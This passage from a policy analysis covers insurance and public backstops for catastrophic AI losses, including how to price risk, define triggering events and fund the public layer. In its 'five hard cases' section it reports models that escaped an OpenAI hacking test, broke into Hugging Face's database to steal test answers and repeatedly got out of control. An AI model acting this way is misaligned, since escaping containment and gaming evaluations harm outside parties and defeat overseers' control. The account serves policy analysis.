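Trout also credits nuclear insurers with judging the overall danger well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of operating records found the insurers' estimate more accurate. But with about 95 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean a serious accident about every four years, and no American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979. Either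 the plants became much safer or the insurers, who can profit even when they are too pessimistic, overestimated the danger.

US deposit insurance shows how risk-based premiums can stop working. Until 1993 the FDIC charged every bank the same rate. It then sorted banks into nine groups by capital and supervisors' ratings, and charged the weaker groups more. In 1996 Congress barred it from charging healthy, well-capitalised banks anything while the insurance fund held at least 1.25 percent of insured deposits. For the next decade more than 90 percent of banks paid nothing. New banks joined for free, and existing banks could take in billions of dollars of new deposits without paying more.

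Congress tied deposit insurance premiums to the size of the FDIC's fund when it should have tied them to risk. The fund filled up in good years, so most banks paid nothing while they were making the loans that later failed. The FDIC resumed charging all banks in 2007, too late to build up much money. By the end of 2009 the fund was about $21 billion in deficit, and the FDIC made banks pay three years of premiums in advance, about $46 billion. An AI insurance pool that stopped collecting fees once it reached a target would have the same flaw, since years without a disaster are weak evidence that one is unlikely.

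Supervisors can also misapply the categories. In May 2008 the federal supervisor of IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, let it count $18 million received that month as if the money had arrived in March, which kept it in the "well capitalised" group. IndyMac failed that July, costing the fund more than $10 billion. Officials who fear a company's collapse have a reason to overlook its weakness, and an agency overseeing a few famous AI developers would face the same pressure.

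The amount of insurance a rocket company must buy varies with each licence. Before a launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the maximum probable loss, the amount that harm to the public has no more than a 1-in-10-million chance of exceeding. The company must insure itself up to that amount or $500 million, whichever is lower. Under a 1988 law, the government undertook to ask Congress for money to cover claims above the insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. A company that flies a safer rocket or a safer route needs less insurance.

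This approach is appealing for AI because a regulator could set a separate insurance requirement for every new model. But FAA engineers can simulate where debris would fall and count the people underneath, and nobody can do that for a model used by thousands of companies. The requirement would also depend heavily on the probability threshold the regulator chose. If a model had a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion accident, the FAA's standard would require its developer to insure the full amount, which no insurer would cover. If the regulator ignored any loss with less than a 2 percent chance, the developer might need only a few hundred million dollars of cover. The formula's inputs can also become outdated. In 2012, GAO found that the FAA was still valuing each casualty at $3 million, as it had since 1988.

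### When the reward is immunity

CSIS offers a different precedent, the SAFETY Act of 2002, which encourages companies to sell anti-terrorism products and services. The Department of Homeland Security examines a product and decides how much insurance its seller must buy. After an attack, the seller's liability cannot exceed that amount, and victims cannot win punitive damages. A higher level of approval gives the seller a presumption of immunity, which victims can overcome only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application.

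The reward therefore comes out of victims' compensation. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM, whose security contractor had approval under the Act, sued more than 1,000 victims for a ruling that it owed them nothing. It settled for up to $800 million before any court decided the question. An AI developer that passed an inspection could instead pay a lower premium, which would reward its care without reducing compensation for the people it might injure.

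### Why cyber insurers did little for security

Private insurers have already tried to make customers safer in cybersecurity, a field much like AI. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe how the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in 2012 to help cyber insurance grow, hoping that insurers would discover which defences worked and give discounts for them. The market grew, but most insurers set prices by a customer's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could expect to pay the same premium.

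Companies hid many cyberattacks, and criminals changed tactics, so one year's claims were a poor guide to the next year's. Insurers did not expect the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020. They also relied on questionnaires. A customer could say in good faith that it required a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to switch this on for old accounts. Proper inspections cost money, and an insurer trying to win customers in a growing market had reason to skip them.

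Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, where experts disagree about how to make a system safe. They conclude that only rules imposed in advance, including compulsory tests, audits and incident reports, will change how developers behave.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require certain controls before selling a policy. AI is also easier to test than a reactor, because an insurer can cheaply attack a working model to see how it fails. Even a crude premium based on a company's size can restrain reckless expansion, because it rises as the company does more, and the insurer doesn't have to measure how careful the company is.

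Trout offers some evidence that cyber insurers' prices allowed for large attacks. In 2017, when WannaCry and NotPetya spread across the world, American cyber insurers paid out only about 32 percent of their premiums. This is evidence that insurers protected themselves, partly with low limits and exclusions, but it doesn't show that their customers became safer. Trout accepts that it is little help in judging whether insurers priced each customer correctly.

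He also concedes to the sceptics that, after some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, to avoid creating evidence of carelessness. This made the company less likely to lose in court but more likely to suffer the same attack again. An AI scheme could prevent this by making investigation reports a condition of cover and by holding developers liable without proof of carelessness, since they would then have less to gain from hiding mistakes.

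The two sides are closer on market structure. When a cyber insurer pays to discover a useful defence, its rivals soon copy it. Like the nuclear pool, a backstop for half a dozen frontier developers would have no rivals, which is a reason to expect better inspections than cyber insurers managed. But its inspectors would have a harder job than the nuclear pool's, because AI systems change faster than reactors. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold between yearly inspections.

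### Certificates, licensed verifiers and secret tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company already requires customers to pass an audit against AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, before it sells them cover. Outside evaluators repeat the tests every quarter, which suits a fast-changing product better than a yearly questionnaire. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. The standard covers the agents that businesses build or use, but the largest losses would probably come from the underlying models.

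The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations. The pilot provisions take effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends in March 2031. Developers join voluntarily. A verifier must reassess a model after a material change to its training data or its use, and the state can remove a verifier whose methods prove faulty.

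CSIS says the state sets the outcomes and the verifiers work out how to measure them. Under the Act, though, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. That leaves much of the standard-setting to private bodies competing for customers.

Verification gives a developer a modest benefit. The developer can show its certificate to a court when someone sues over an injury or damaged property, but not when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case. It loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. A bill in Ohio, still in committee in August, would go much further by creating a presumption that a verified developer was not liable, as the higher level of SAFETY Act approval does.

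Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. Banks took their business to whichever agency gave the most generous ratings. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that the bills bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Fathom, the non-profit that devised the verifier model, paid for the CSIS report.

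The reply deals with bribery better than with developers shopping around for a lenient verifier, because a verifier with no shares in a developer still loses a customer if it fails the developer's model. The rating agencies also had some supervision, contrary to what CSIS suggests, since the Securities and Exchange Commission began to oversee them in 2007, though that was too late to affect most of the bad ratings. Under a backstop, a simple remedy for shopping around is that the agency that would have to pay for a disaster could assign a verifier to each developer and pay the verifier out of the developer's fee.

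Some AI dangers are too sensitive for private inspectors to examine. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, so insurers could not assess it themselves. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re wrote in a June 2026 analysis, quoted by CSIS, that insurers must "price uncertainty rather than risk". The government can test whether a model helps with nuclear or biological weapons, and could give insurers the summary scores that Trout and colleagues propose.

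Even a coarse score would help an insurer estimate its costs. Suppose the government sorts models into two bands, with a 0.5 percent and a 1 percent yearly chance of a full claim on a $2 billion catastrophe policy. An insurer that had sold a developer this policy could use the score to tell whether to expect an average cost of $10 million or $20 million a year. But the developer could not contest a secret test in public, and officials might go easy on a company whose models the armed forces rely on. A pool could reduce both problems by employing a few engineers with security clearances to read the full results.

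### A fee for every training run

The most ambitious plan for risk-based pricing is the government indemnity programme that Trout proposed in 2024. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, based on a yearly survey of experts. The state would indemnify developers directly, so that each would pay for its own risk without an insurer in between. A government agency would first estimate the harm that various disasters would do. Independent experts, and a much smaller number of developers, would then estimate how likely those disasters were for a model trained with a given amount of computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Their answers would set the year's scale of fees, and the government would spend some of the money on safety research that developers had also chosen to fund.

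If the experts put the chance of the $100 billion accident at 0.5 percent for one model, the fee for the unpaid $80 billion would be $400 million. Trout describes this fee as a kind of tax on dangerous activity. But like the nuclear indemnity fee, it would not reward care if the survey asked only about a model's size. The questions could also specify particular safeguards, so that a developer that adopted them would pay a lower fee.

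### Paying experts to be honest

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004 and that needs no record of past disasters. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The score is:

ln(x ÷ y) + Σ xⱼ × ln(pⱼ ÷ xⱼ)

In the first part, x is the share of experts who gave the same answer as this expert, and y is the geometric average of the predictions of that share. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. The second part compares the expert's prediction for each possible answer, pⱼ, with the actual share, xⱼ, and adds up the results. The sum is zero if every prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

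Suppose the programme asks 100 experts whether a model of a certain size has more than a 0.5 percent chance of causing a given disaster.

| | Experts who answered yes | Experts who answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 40 | 60 |
| Share of yes answers they predicted | 35 percent | 20 percent |
| Score for their answer | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| Score for their prediction | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total, after rounding | 0.46 | −0.31 |

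The average prediction was that 25 percent would answer yes, but 40 percent did, so the yes answers earned a positive score. If the programme paid everyone $10,000 to take part and added or subtracted $10,000 per point, the worried experts would receive about $14,600 each and the others about $6,900.

The rule rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. The experts who privately thought the model dangerous expected 35 percent to agree with them, and could guess that less worried colleagues would predict a lower share. They therefore expected "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. The other 60 wrongly expected the same of "no".

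### Collusion, thin evidence and extinction

A developer would gain far more from a lower fee than from these rewards. Suppose the fee depends on the average estimate of 200 people, which is 0.5 percent. A developer that answered zero would cut the average by 0.0025 percentage points and save $2 million, while risking only a few thousand dollars in scoring rewards. Much larger rewards could overcome this, but Trout's other remedy, leaving a developer's answer out of its own fee, would be far cheaper.

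Six developers could still agree to answer zero, saving each of them about $10 million per training run. Trout points out that any of them could gain by breaking the pact, since a higher estimate would raise its rivals' fees. But that gives developers a reason to exaggerate the danger. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. Using the median instead of the average would also help, because six extreme answers out of 200 would barely change the median.

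Independent experts are harder to find than the plan implies. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for developers or hope to, and others have campaigned against those developers. Participants could also undermine the method by polling one another beforehand, so Trout would ban private surveys just before the official one.

The scoring rule draws out what experts believe, so if none of them has good evidence about a rare disaster, the fee will reflect honest guesses that may be wrong. The only test of the rule that Trout cites comes from marketing research. Honest guesses from independent experts are still better than an estimate from the developer that will pay the fee, or than charging no fee.

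Experts' guesses about risk matter most for harms that would leave no survivors to claim compensation. Suppose the fee had to reflect the death of all 340 million Americans, valued at $13 million each, close to the figure federal agencies use to weigh the benefits of safety rules. If experts put the chance at one in a million per training run, the fee would be about $4.4 billion. At one in 100 million, it would be about $44 million. No evidence could settle which estimate was right, and the difference would decide whether developers trained the model at all.

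No government could compensate for a disaster that killed everyone, so a fee for that risk would work only as a deterrent, and calling it insurance would be misleading. Unlike liability, though, the fee would make the developer pay before the disaster. A legislature might do better to charge fees for disasters that the state could compensate, and to ban or license training runs that experts think might kill everyone.

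### Matching developers' spending on safety

Under Trout's plan, each developer would choose which safety projects to support, and the programme would add to those contributions using a formula called quadratic financing, which sets a project's total funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions.

If four developers gave $1 million each, the total would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, and the programme would add $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the programme would add nothing. The formula favours research that several companies find useful, which each is tempted to let the others fund.

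Matching also rewards developers for disguising the source of their contributions. A developer that split its $4 million between its own account and three friendly firms would collect the same $12 million. Administrators would need to verify who funded each contribution, though this is easier with a few large companies than with the public. They would also need to cap the match so that a popular project could not use up the money meant for victims.

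### What Trout has proposed since

Trout has moved away from having the government set the price. The developers' mutual he proposed in 2025 would set its own premiums. He thinks engineers on loan from the developers could help the mutual understand the models. He would accept only insurers with a high financial rating, so that developers could not press a financially weak insurer to undercharge them.

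He still expects a public layer to be needed above the private one, but wrote in his 2025 article that "considerable work remains" before governments could price it by risk. He suggested using prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Bets are of limited use for the worst disasters, because winners might not be alive to collect, or nobody might be able to pay them. A mutual's premiums could give the government a better starting point, since its members would lose money if it set them too low.

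### Rehearsing the loss

Experts and insurers can only price the disasters they have thought of. Trout finds that insurers have done fairly well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and did reasonably well during COVID-19, but business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the government make insurers estimate losses from hypothetical AI disasters, as the Treasury already does for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an attack, and all but the smallest insurers must estimate what it would cost them and the public. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware shuts down a large cloud provider for up to a week. For an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, the estimate was more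 than $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

An AI version could cover scenarios such as a widely used model corrupting hospital records, or someone using one to attack the power grid. Carpenter and colleagues think this would help regulators find weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and calm exaggerated fears by making insurers estimate the losses from each scenario. Trout and colleagues also want the Federal Insurance Office to include AI catastrophes in its terrorism exercise.

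The method estimates how much a disaster would cost, but a premium also depends on how likely the disaster is, which a survey of experts could estimate. Officials would also need to ask insurers about the losses their policies exclude, because a public layer would exist to pay those losses. An insurer that has excluded AI losses could truthfully answer that the failure of a shared model would cost it very little, even though the failure would ruin its customers. If insurers covered only $5 billion of a $100 billion accident, their answers would add up to $5 billion.

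## What event would trigger public payment

A public backstop for AI losses would need a trigger, meaning rules for deciding whether losses from a disaster qualify for public money. American law already has triggers for terrorism and severe nuclear accidents, but officials have never found that an event met either one.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has five parts. The table shows how TRIA, the terrorism insurance law, deals with each.

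| Part | What the law must settle | Answer under TRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | Which disasters count | A dangerous act meant to coerce the public or the government |
| Causal link | How closely a loss must be tied to the event | The loss must result from the act |
| Loss threshold | How large the losses must be | Over $5 million to certify, over $200 million before the Treasury pays |
| Time window | Which losses count together | Those from attacks in one calendar year |
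| Decision-maker | Who decides | The Treasury Secretary, with no appeal to the courts |

The cause of a loss is usually easy to show after a bombing but would often be hard to show after an AI failure. Suppose thieves use a model to write one convincing email in a long fraud that would probably have worked anyway. The theft arguably "arises out of" AI, the phrase used in the standard insurance exclusions. It is less clear that the model materially contributed to the theft, and a test limited to losses that AI made possible would exclude it.

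Some victims could go uncompensated if insurers exclude AI losses that a public scheme doesn't cover. According to CSIS, the insurer W.R. Berkley's exclusion removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a public scheme covered only harm to which a model materially contributed, the insurer and the government might both refuse to pay for a fraud in which AI played only a minor part. Congress could prevent this by requiring insurers to keep covering any AI loss outside the public definition.

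A threshold can also create disputes. Suppose one small insurer, with a $10 million deductible under TRIA, covered all the losses from an attack. It would pay all of a $199 million loss but only about $48 million of a $201 million loss, with the Treasury paying the other $153 million. An AI law could avoid this jump by covering only the part of a loss above the threshold, so that a $2 million error in the estimate would change the public payment by no more than $2 million.

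The time window and the definition of a single event determine which losses are counted together. Larry Silverstein, who held the lease on the World Trade Center, had insured it for about $3.5 billion per occurrence and argued that each plane strike was a separate occurrence. In 2004, juries found one occurrence under some insurers' wording and two under others', which raised the most he could collect to about $4.6 billion. The planes struck 17 minutes apart, but a defect in an AI model might cause losses for months.

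### Boston and Three Mile Island

In April 2013, two bombs at the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called the bombing an act of terrorism the next day, but no Treasury Secretary has certified it under TRIA. The most likely reason is the $5 million minimum, which Hemenway also notes. Most of the harm was to people, and TRIA does not count health insurance losses, so the losses that did count were probably below the minimum.

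Certifying the Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism could have hurt some local businesses. When a firm turns down terrorism cover, its insurer usually excludes only certified acts from its ordinary policy. A restaurant near the finish line that had turned down the cover could therefore still claim, because the bombing was never certified. If it had been, the restaurant would have lost that protection, and TRIA would not have helped, because the Treasury shares only losses insured under terrorism cover. An AI law should ensure that certifying a disaster never cancels a victim's private insurance.

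The Boston Marathon bombing is weak evidence of how the Treasury would treat a $50 billion attack, when it would be under intense pressure to certify the event. Certification could still take a long time, because rules the Treasury adopted in 2016 require it to tell the public when it is reviewing an event but set no deadline for the decision.

Reactor owners give up most of their legal defences only if the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which requires both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage beyond the site. One of its tests for a release is a whole-body dose of more than 20 rem. The highest dose anyone outside the plant could have received from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident was about 0.1 rem. About a year later, in April 1980, the NRC ruled that the accident did not qualify.

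Nuclear insurers pay for harm to the public whether or not the NRC makes a declaration, and they had already paid evacuated families, so the ruling did not stop compensation. But the ruling left the plant's owner free to argue that it had not been careless. About 2,000 people who blamed their illnesses on the accident sued and eventually lost because they could not show that they had received a harmful dose, which they would have had to show even after a declaration.

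An AI scheme could likewise pay for urgent needs at once and classify the disaster later. Classification would be harder, though, because AI has no equivalent of a radiation dose that investigators can compare with a fixed limit.

### The Merck dispute

Insurance contracts also have triggers, and courts settle disputes over them. In June 2017 NotPetya, malware that spread from a Ukrainian accounting program, disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and the United States soon blamed Russia's military for the attack.

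A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck, and an appeals court agreed in 2023, holding that the exclusion was about military action and so did not apply to an attack on a civilian company's computers. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, the day before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear the case. CSIS warns that if the AI trigger is vague, similar litigation could take up a federal programme's first decade.

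The case is good evidence of what happens when insurers apply old wording to a new kind of loss. It is a less reliable guide to a public scheme, because Congress can make an official's decision final, as it did for terrorism and nuclear accidents. A final decision would prevent years of litigation over certification, but it would leave victims without a remedy if an official refused for political reasons. An administration that had promoted AI might be reluctant to certify that an American model had caused a disaster. Congress could reduce that danger by treating an event as certified unless, within 60 days, the official rejected it and published the reasons.

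Insurers have since rewritten the exclusion. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told the insurers in its market to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, and to agree with customers on how to decide who was responsible for an attack. A foreign government's attack using an AI model could therefore fall under both an AI exclusion and the exclusion for state-backed attacks.

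### Definitions written for other purposes

Two states have defined catastrophic AI risk in law, but neither did so to pay victims. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

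The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. SB 53 counts a model as "frontier" only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

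The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) uses the same definition but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Its final text, *S. 8828*, does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. A backstop would need the same rule, because a disaster could reduce the market value of technology companies by far more than the losses of the people it injured.

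*Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, to decide when the government could block a model's release. The two figures are roughly consistent, since 51 deaths at $13 million each, close to the federal value of a statistical life, come to $663 million. But they are too low for deciding when taxpayers should pay, because the developer in the $100 billion example could cover a $1 billion accident 20 times over.

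Congress could still use a low threshold in a backstop by separating recognition of an event from payment. For example, $1 billion in harm might require the developer to preserve its records and officials to start measuring losses, while public payments would begin only at $20 billion.

The word "foreseeable" is a larger problem. SB 53 requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk, but a risk counts as catastrophic only if it was foreseeable. That limit is reasonable in a law about what developers must plan for. In a compensation law, it would exclude the disasters that insurers are least able to price, even though the victims would need help just as much.

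Trout's Critical AI Occurrence is broader because it includes near misses. That suits a rule on developers' liability, because if a model injured ten people in an accident that nearly killed thousands, those ten would not have to prove carelessness. But a public layer of coverage would have nothing to pay after a near miss, and Trout does not specify any amounts.

Gregory Allen, writing for CSIS, wants Congress to specify in advance a category of foundation model failure, a threshold for total losses and an official with power to certify the event. He suggests no amounts and leaves out the causal link and the time window, where many of the disputes would arise. The word "failure" could also exclude misuse, because a model that helps a terrorist may be working as its developer built it.

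### Paying on a measured loss

An index-based trigger depends on a measurement, such as the total loss across an industry, so officials have less to argue about. One model is Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit. Since February 2025 it has graded large cyber incidents in Britain from one to five, based on their estimated cost and how many organisations they affect. A committee of experts decides the grades. The centre makes no payments itself, but insurers and investors can refer to its grades in their contracts.

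The Cyber Monitoring Centre graded the attack on Jaguar Land Rover as a category 3 event only about seven weeks after it began. The Centre has also had to decide what counts as one event. In 2025 it treated attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as a single event because they happened close together and the same group had claimed responsibility. It left out an attack on Harrods because it had too little information. A trigger based on measurement therefore still relies on judgement about causes.

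The estimates are also uncertain. The centre put the loss from the Jaguar Land Rover attack at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. If a scheme had paid out on losses above £2 billion, its administrators could not have told from this estimate whether the attack qualified.

An index used to trigger public payment for AI losses would have to count uninsured losses. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent. An index of insured losses would have counted about $1 billion of this at most, and it would count an even smaller share after an AI failure if most policies excluded AI.

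The index also should not determine how much each victim receives. Suppose a model failure cost 50,000 businesses an average of $600,000, and the government paid each one that amount. A clinic that had lost $5 million would be $4.4 million short, while a shop that had lost $50,000 would receive $550,000 more than it lost. Investors in catastrophe bonds accept this kind of mismatch, which insurers call basis risk, in return for speed. A public scheme could use the index to decide whether an event qualified, then pay victims a modest advance and the rest once they proved their losses.

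### Five hard cases

The table applies these definitions to five cases. Each case except the Hugging Face intrusion involves $30 billion of harm. Neither Allen nor the Cyber Monitoring Centre has set a threshold for public payment, so the table uses an assumed threshold of $5 billion of losses within a year for both.

| Case | SB 53 and RAISE Act wording | Trout's definition | Allen's elements (CSIS) | Loss index | Should the public pay? |
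|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | No | Possibly, as a near miss | No | No | No |
| One defect causes thousands of small losses | Probably not | Yes, if total losses count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign state attacks with a commercial model | Sometimes | Yes, if the law lists the threat | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, for civilian losses |
| A downloadable model whose developer cannot pay | Only for the largest models | Yes, with nobody to sue | Yes, if a model failed | Yes | Yes |
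| Harm that builds up over ten years | No | Unclear | No | No | Usually not |

The Hugging Face intrusion happened in July 2026, when models escaped from OpenAI's test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI (2026), they got out through the one service that linked the test environment to outside software. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, called ExploitGym, and broke into its production database to get them.

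A trigger for public payment should not require victims to identify the responsible developer before they receive help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, but it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that the models were its own. Had the damage been catastrophic, victims would have spent those days unable to name a developer to sue.

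Mission Local (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, and that a Californian official told an August hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The models' conduct fits two of the three kinds of conduct the law covers, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from control, but nobody was hurt and no known loss approached $1 billion. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations concerns only models that deceive their developer during a test designed to provoke deception, so it is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests.

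Taxpayers should not pay for a loss that OpenAI can easily afford, but the case shows how hard it would be to certify what caused a loss. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but withheld details from the attorney general (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Whoever certifies AI disasters would need the power to demand a developer's records.

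Private insurers struggle to cover accumulation risk, in which a single defect harms many victims. Suppose a widely used model starts corrupting payroll records, costing 50,000 businesses $600,000 each. This would probably not qualify under the state definitions, however large the total, because an accidental error involves no weapon, crime or escape. A court might also treat the losses as 50,000 incidents instead of one.

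A public backstop should cover losses that share a cause, so its definition of a triggering event should group them together. Congress could count all the harm from the same defect within 12 months of the first loss as one event. Investigators would still have to separate businesses that the defect harmed from those that had used the model badly, and the developer would usually hold the best evidence.

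**An attack by a foreign government** would qualify under the state laws if a model gave expert help with a biological weapon. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when humans exercise no meaningful oversight. If military hackers directed a model at every step while it shut down a power grid, the attack might not qualify, even though the victims' losses would be the same.

A definition that depends on the attacker's identity would also delay payment, because victims may not know at first who attacked them, as happened to Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a state had carried out that intrusion, "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". TRIA would not reliably cover state attacks, since an attack like NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine, may harm American companies without any attempt to coerce Americans.

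The public should cover civilian losses from such an attack, but an AI scheme may be the wrong way to do it. Attackers increasingly use AI for some part of their work, so a loose causal test would turn an AI backstop into general cyber insurance. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies proposes a separate federal cyber programme, which would avoid disputes over how much the model had helped.

The developer of a freely downloadable model may be bankrupt, abroad or a small research group. Hugging Face's defenders used such a model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, after commercial models refused to analyse the attack, and nobody could have withdrawn it from them. SB 53 would not apply to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even if it did as much damage as a larger one.

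When victims cannot identify or successfully sue a liable company, the choice of public instrument matters more than the definition of the triggering event. An indemnity may pay nothing in that case, but public reinsurance of the victims' own insurance policies, or a public fund, could pay without a defendant. Victims of a noncommercial model would need the money just as much as victims of a commercial one, so the trigger should depend on what the model did and how much harm followed, with no minimum size for the model or its developer.

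**Harm that builds up over years** would rarely meet any of these definitions. Suppose a medical model recommends slightly wrong drug doses and causes $3 billion of injuries a year for ten years. The injuries total $30 billion, but no single year passes the $5 billion threshold. This is usually the right result, because regulators, courts and insurers have time to notice the harm and make the developer correct it. If compensation were still inadequate, a permanent fund for individual injuries, like the one for vaccines, would work better than an emergency scheme.

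A sudden event can have slow effects. People exposed to a pathogen in one week might fall ill over the following years, and a law that sorted losses by claim date could leave the later victims with nothing. Congress could instead assign every loss to the date of the event that caused it. Price-Anderson already allows a court dividing limited funds after a nuclear accident to set money aside for injuries not yet discovered.

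## Who would pay for the public layer

To pay victims the $80 billion that the developer in the example cannot, a government could use general tax revenue, impose surcharges after the disaster, or collect a levy beforehand. The levy comes closest to charging the companies that create the risk, but a new levy fund would hold very little for years, so the government would also need authority to borrow.

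### Leaving the cost with taxpayers

The government could borrow the $80 billion and never ask the industry to repay it. At 4 percent, interest would cost $3.2 billion a year, or about $24 for each American household. No agency would have to design a levy or decide who owed it.

One argument for having taxpayers fund the public layer is that people who never buy AI may still gain from cheaper goods or new medicines. But developers would get free protection, worth an average of $800 million a year in the example, which would encourage them to expand. Congress would also see no cost until a disaster, as happened with the flood programme's discounts.

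Charging after a loss instead of in advance saves little administrative work. In a 2017 report on ways to pay for terrorism cover, GAO cited a Treasury estimate that charging in advance would take 15 to 20 more full-time staff, compared with three to manage contractors after an attack. That charge would have involved more than 1,000 insurers, while an AI levy might involve half a dozen developers.

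### Surcharges after the disaster

TRIA, the terrorism insurance law, charges nothing in advance. The consolidated text of the Act, the U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, already appropriates whatever sums are needed for the federal share of losses. The Treasury can therefore pay insurers without a new vote, which Congress has not arranged for nuclear damage above the liability cap. After a certified attack, the Treasury may have to recover some of the money through surcharges on commercial insurance policies. The amount it must collect is:

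1.4 × (the smaller of L and R − U)

To work out how much it must collect, the Treasury starts with the industry's insured loss or a threshold, whichever is smaller. The threshold is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years, which is $58.7 billion for 2026. The Treasury then subtracts the part of the loss that insurers bear through their deductibles and their 20 percent share above them. If the result is negative, it doesn't have to collect anything.

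Webel worked through the rule for 2022, when the threshold was $42.7 billion, assuming that deductibles absorb 30 percent of any loss. The table uses the same assumption with the 2026 threshold.

| Insured loss | Insurers bear | Treasury pays | Treasury must later collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $8.8 billion | $11.2 billion | $15.7 billion |
| $50 billion | $22 billion | $28 billion | $39.2 billion |
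| $75 billion | $33 billion | $42 billion | $36 billion |
| $100 billion | $44 billion | $56 billion | $20.6 billion |

Policyholders would have to repay almost twice as much through compulsory surcharges after a $50 billion attack as after a $100 billion one. Taxpayers bear more of the largest losses because Congress wanted the industry to carry a fixed amount and the public to help beyond it. In 2022 a $100 billion loss would have required no surcharge, because the threshold was lower. The Treasury may recover the rest of its spending through optional surcharges, but it must consider the state of the insurance market and whether small firms can afford them. Optional surcharges cannot exceed 3 percent of a policy's premium in a year, while compulsory ones have no such limit.

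Budget rules seem to explain the extra 40 percent better than the cost of borrowing does. Webel reports that Congress first set the rate above 100 percent in 2007. The Congressional Budget Office judged that renewing the programme at 133 percent would not add to the deficit, and the next renewal, at 140 percent, reduced it. Because of the same rules, the Treasury must collect every compulsory surcharge for any attack since January 2024 by 30 September 2029.

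After a $50 billion attack in 2026, the Treasury would have less than three years to collect $39.2 billion. If it started in January 2027, it would need about $14 billion a year, or 4.4 percent of the $327 billion in premiums subject to the surcharge. GAO compared two hypothetical $40 billion attacks under an earlier version of these deadlines. With 21 months to collect, commercial premiums would rise by 6 percent if insurers passed on a fixed surcharge, and by 17 percent if they raised prices enough to make up for lost customers. With three more years, premiums would rise by 3 and 8 percent, respectively. An AI law should allow much more time, since a disaster would probably have weakened the economy already.

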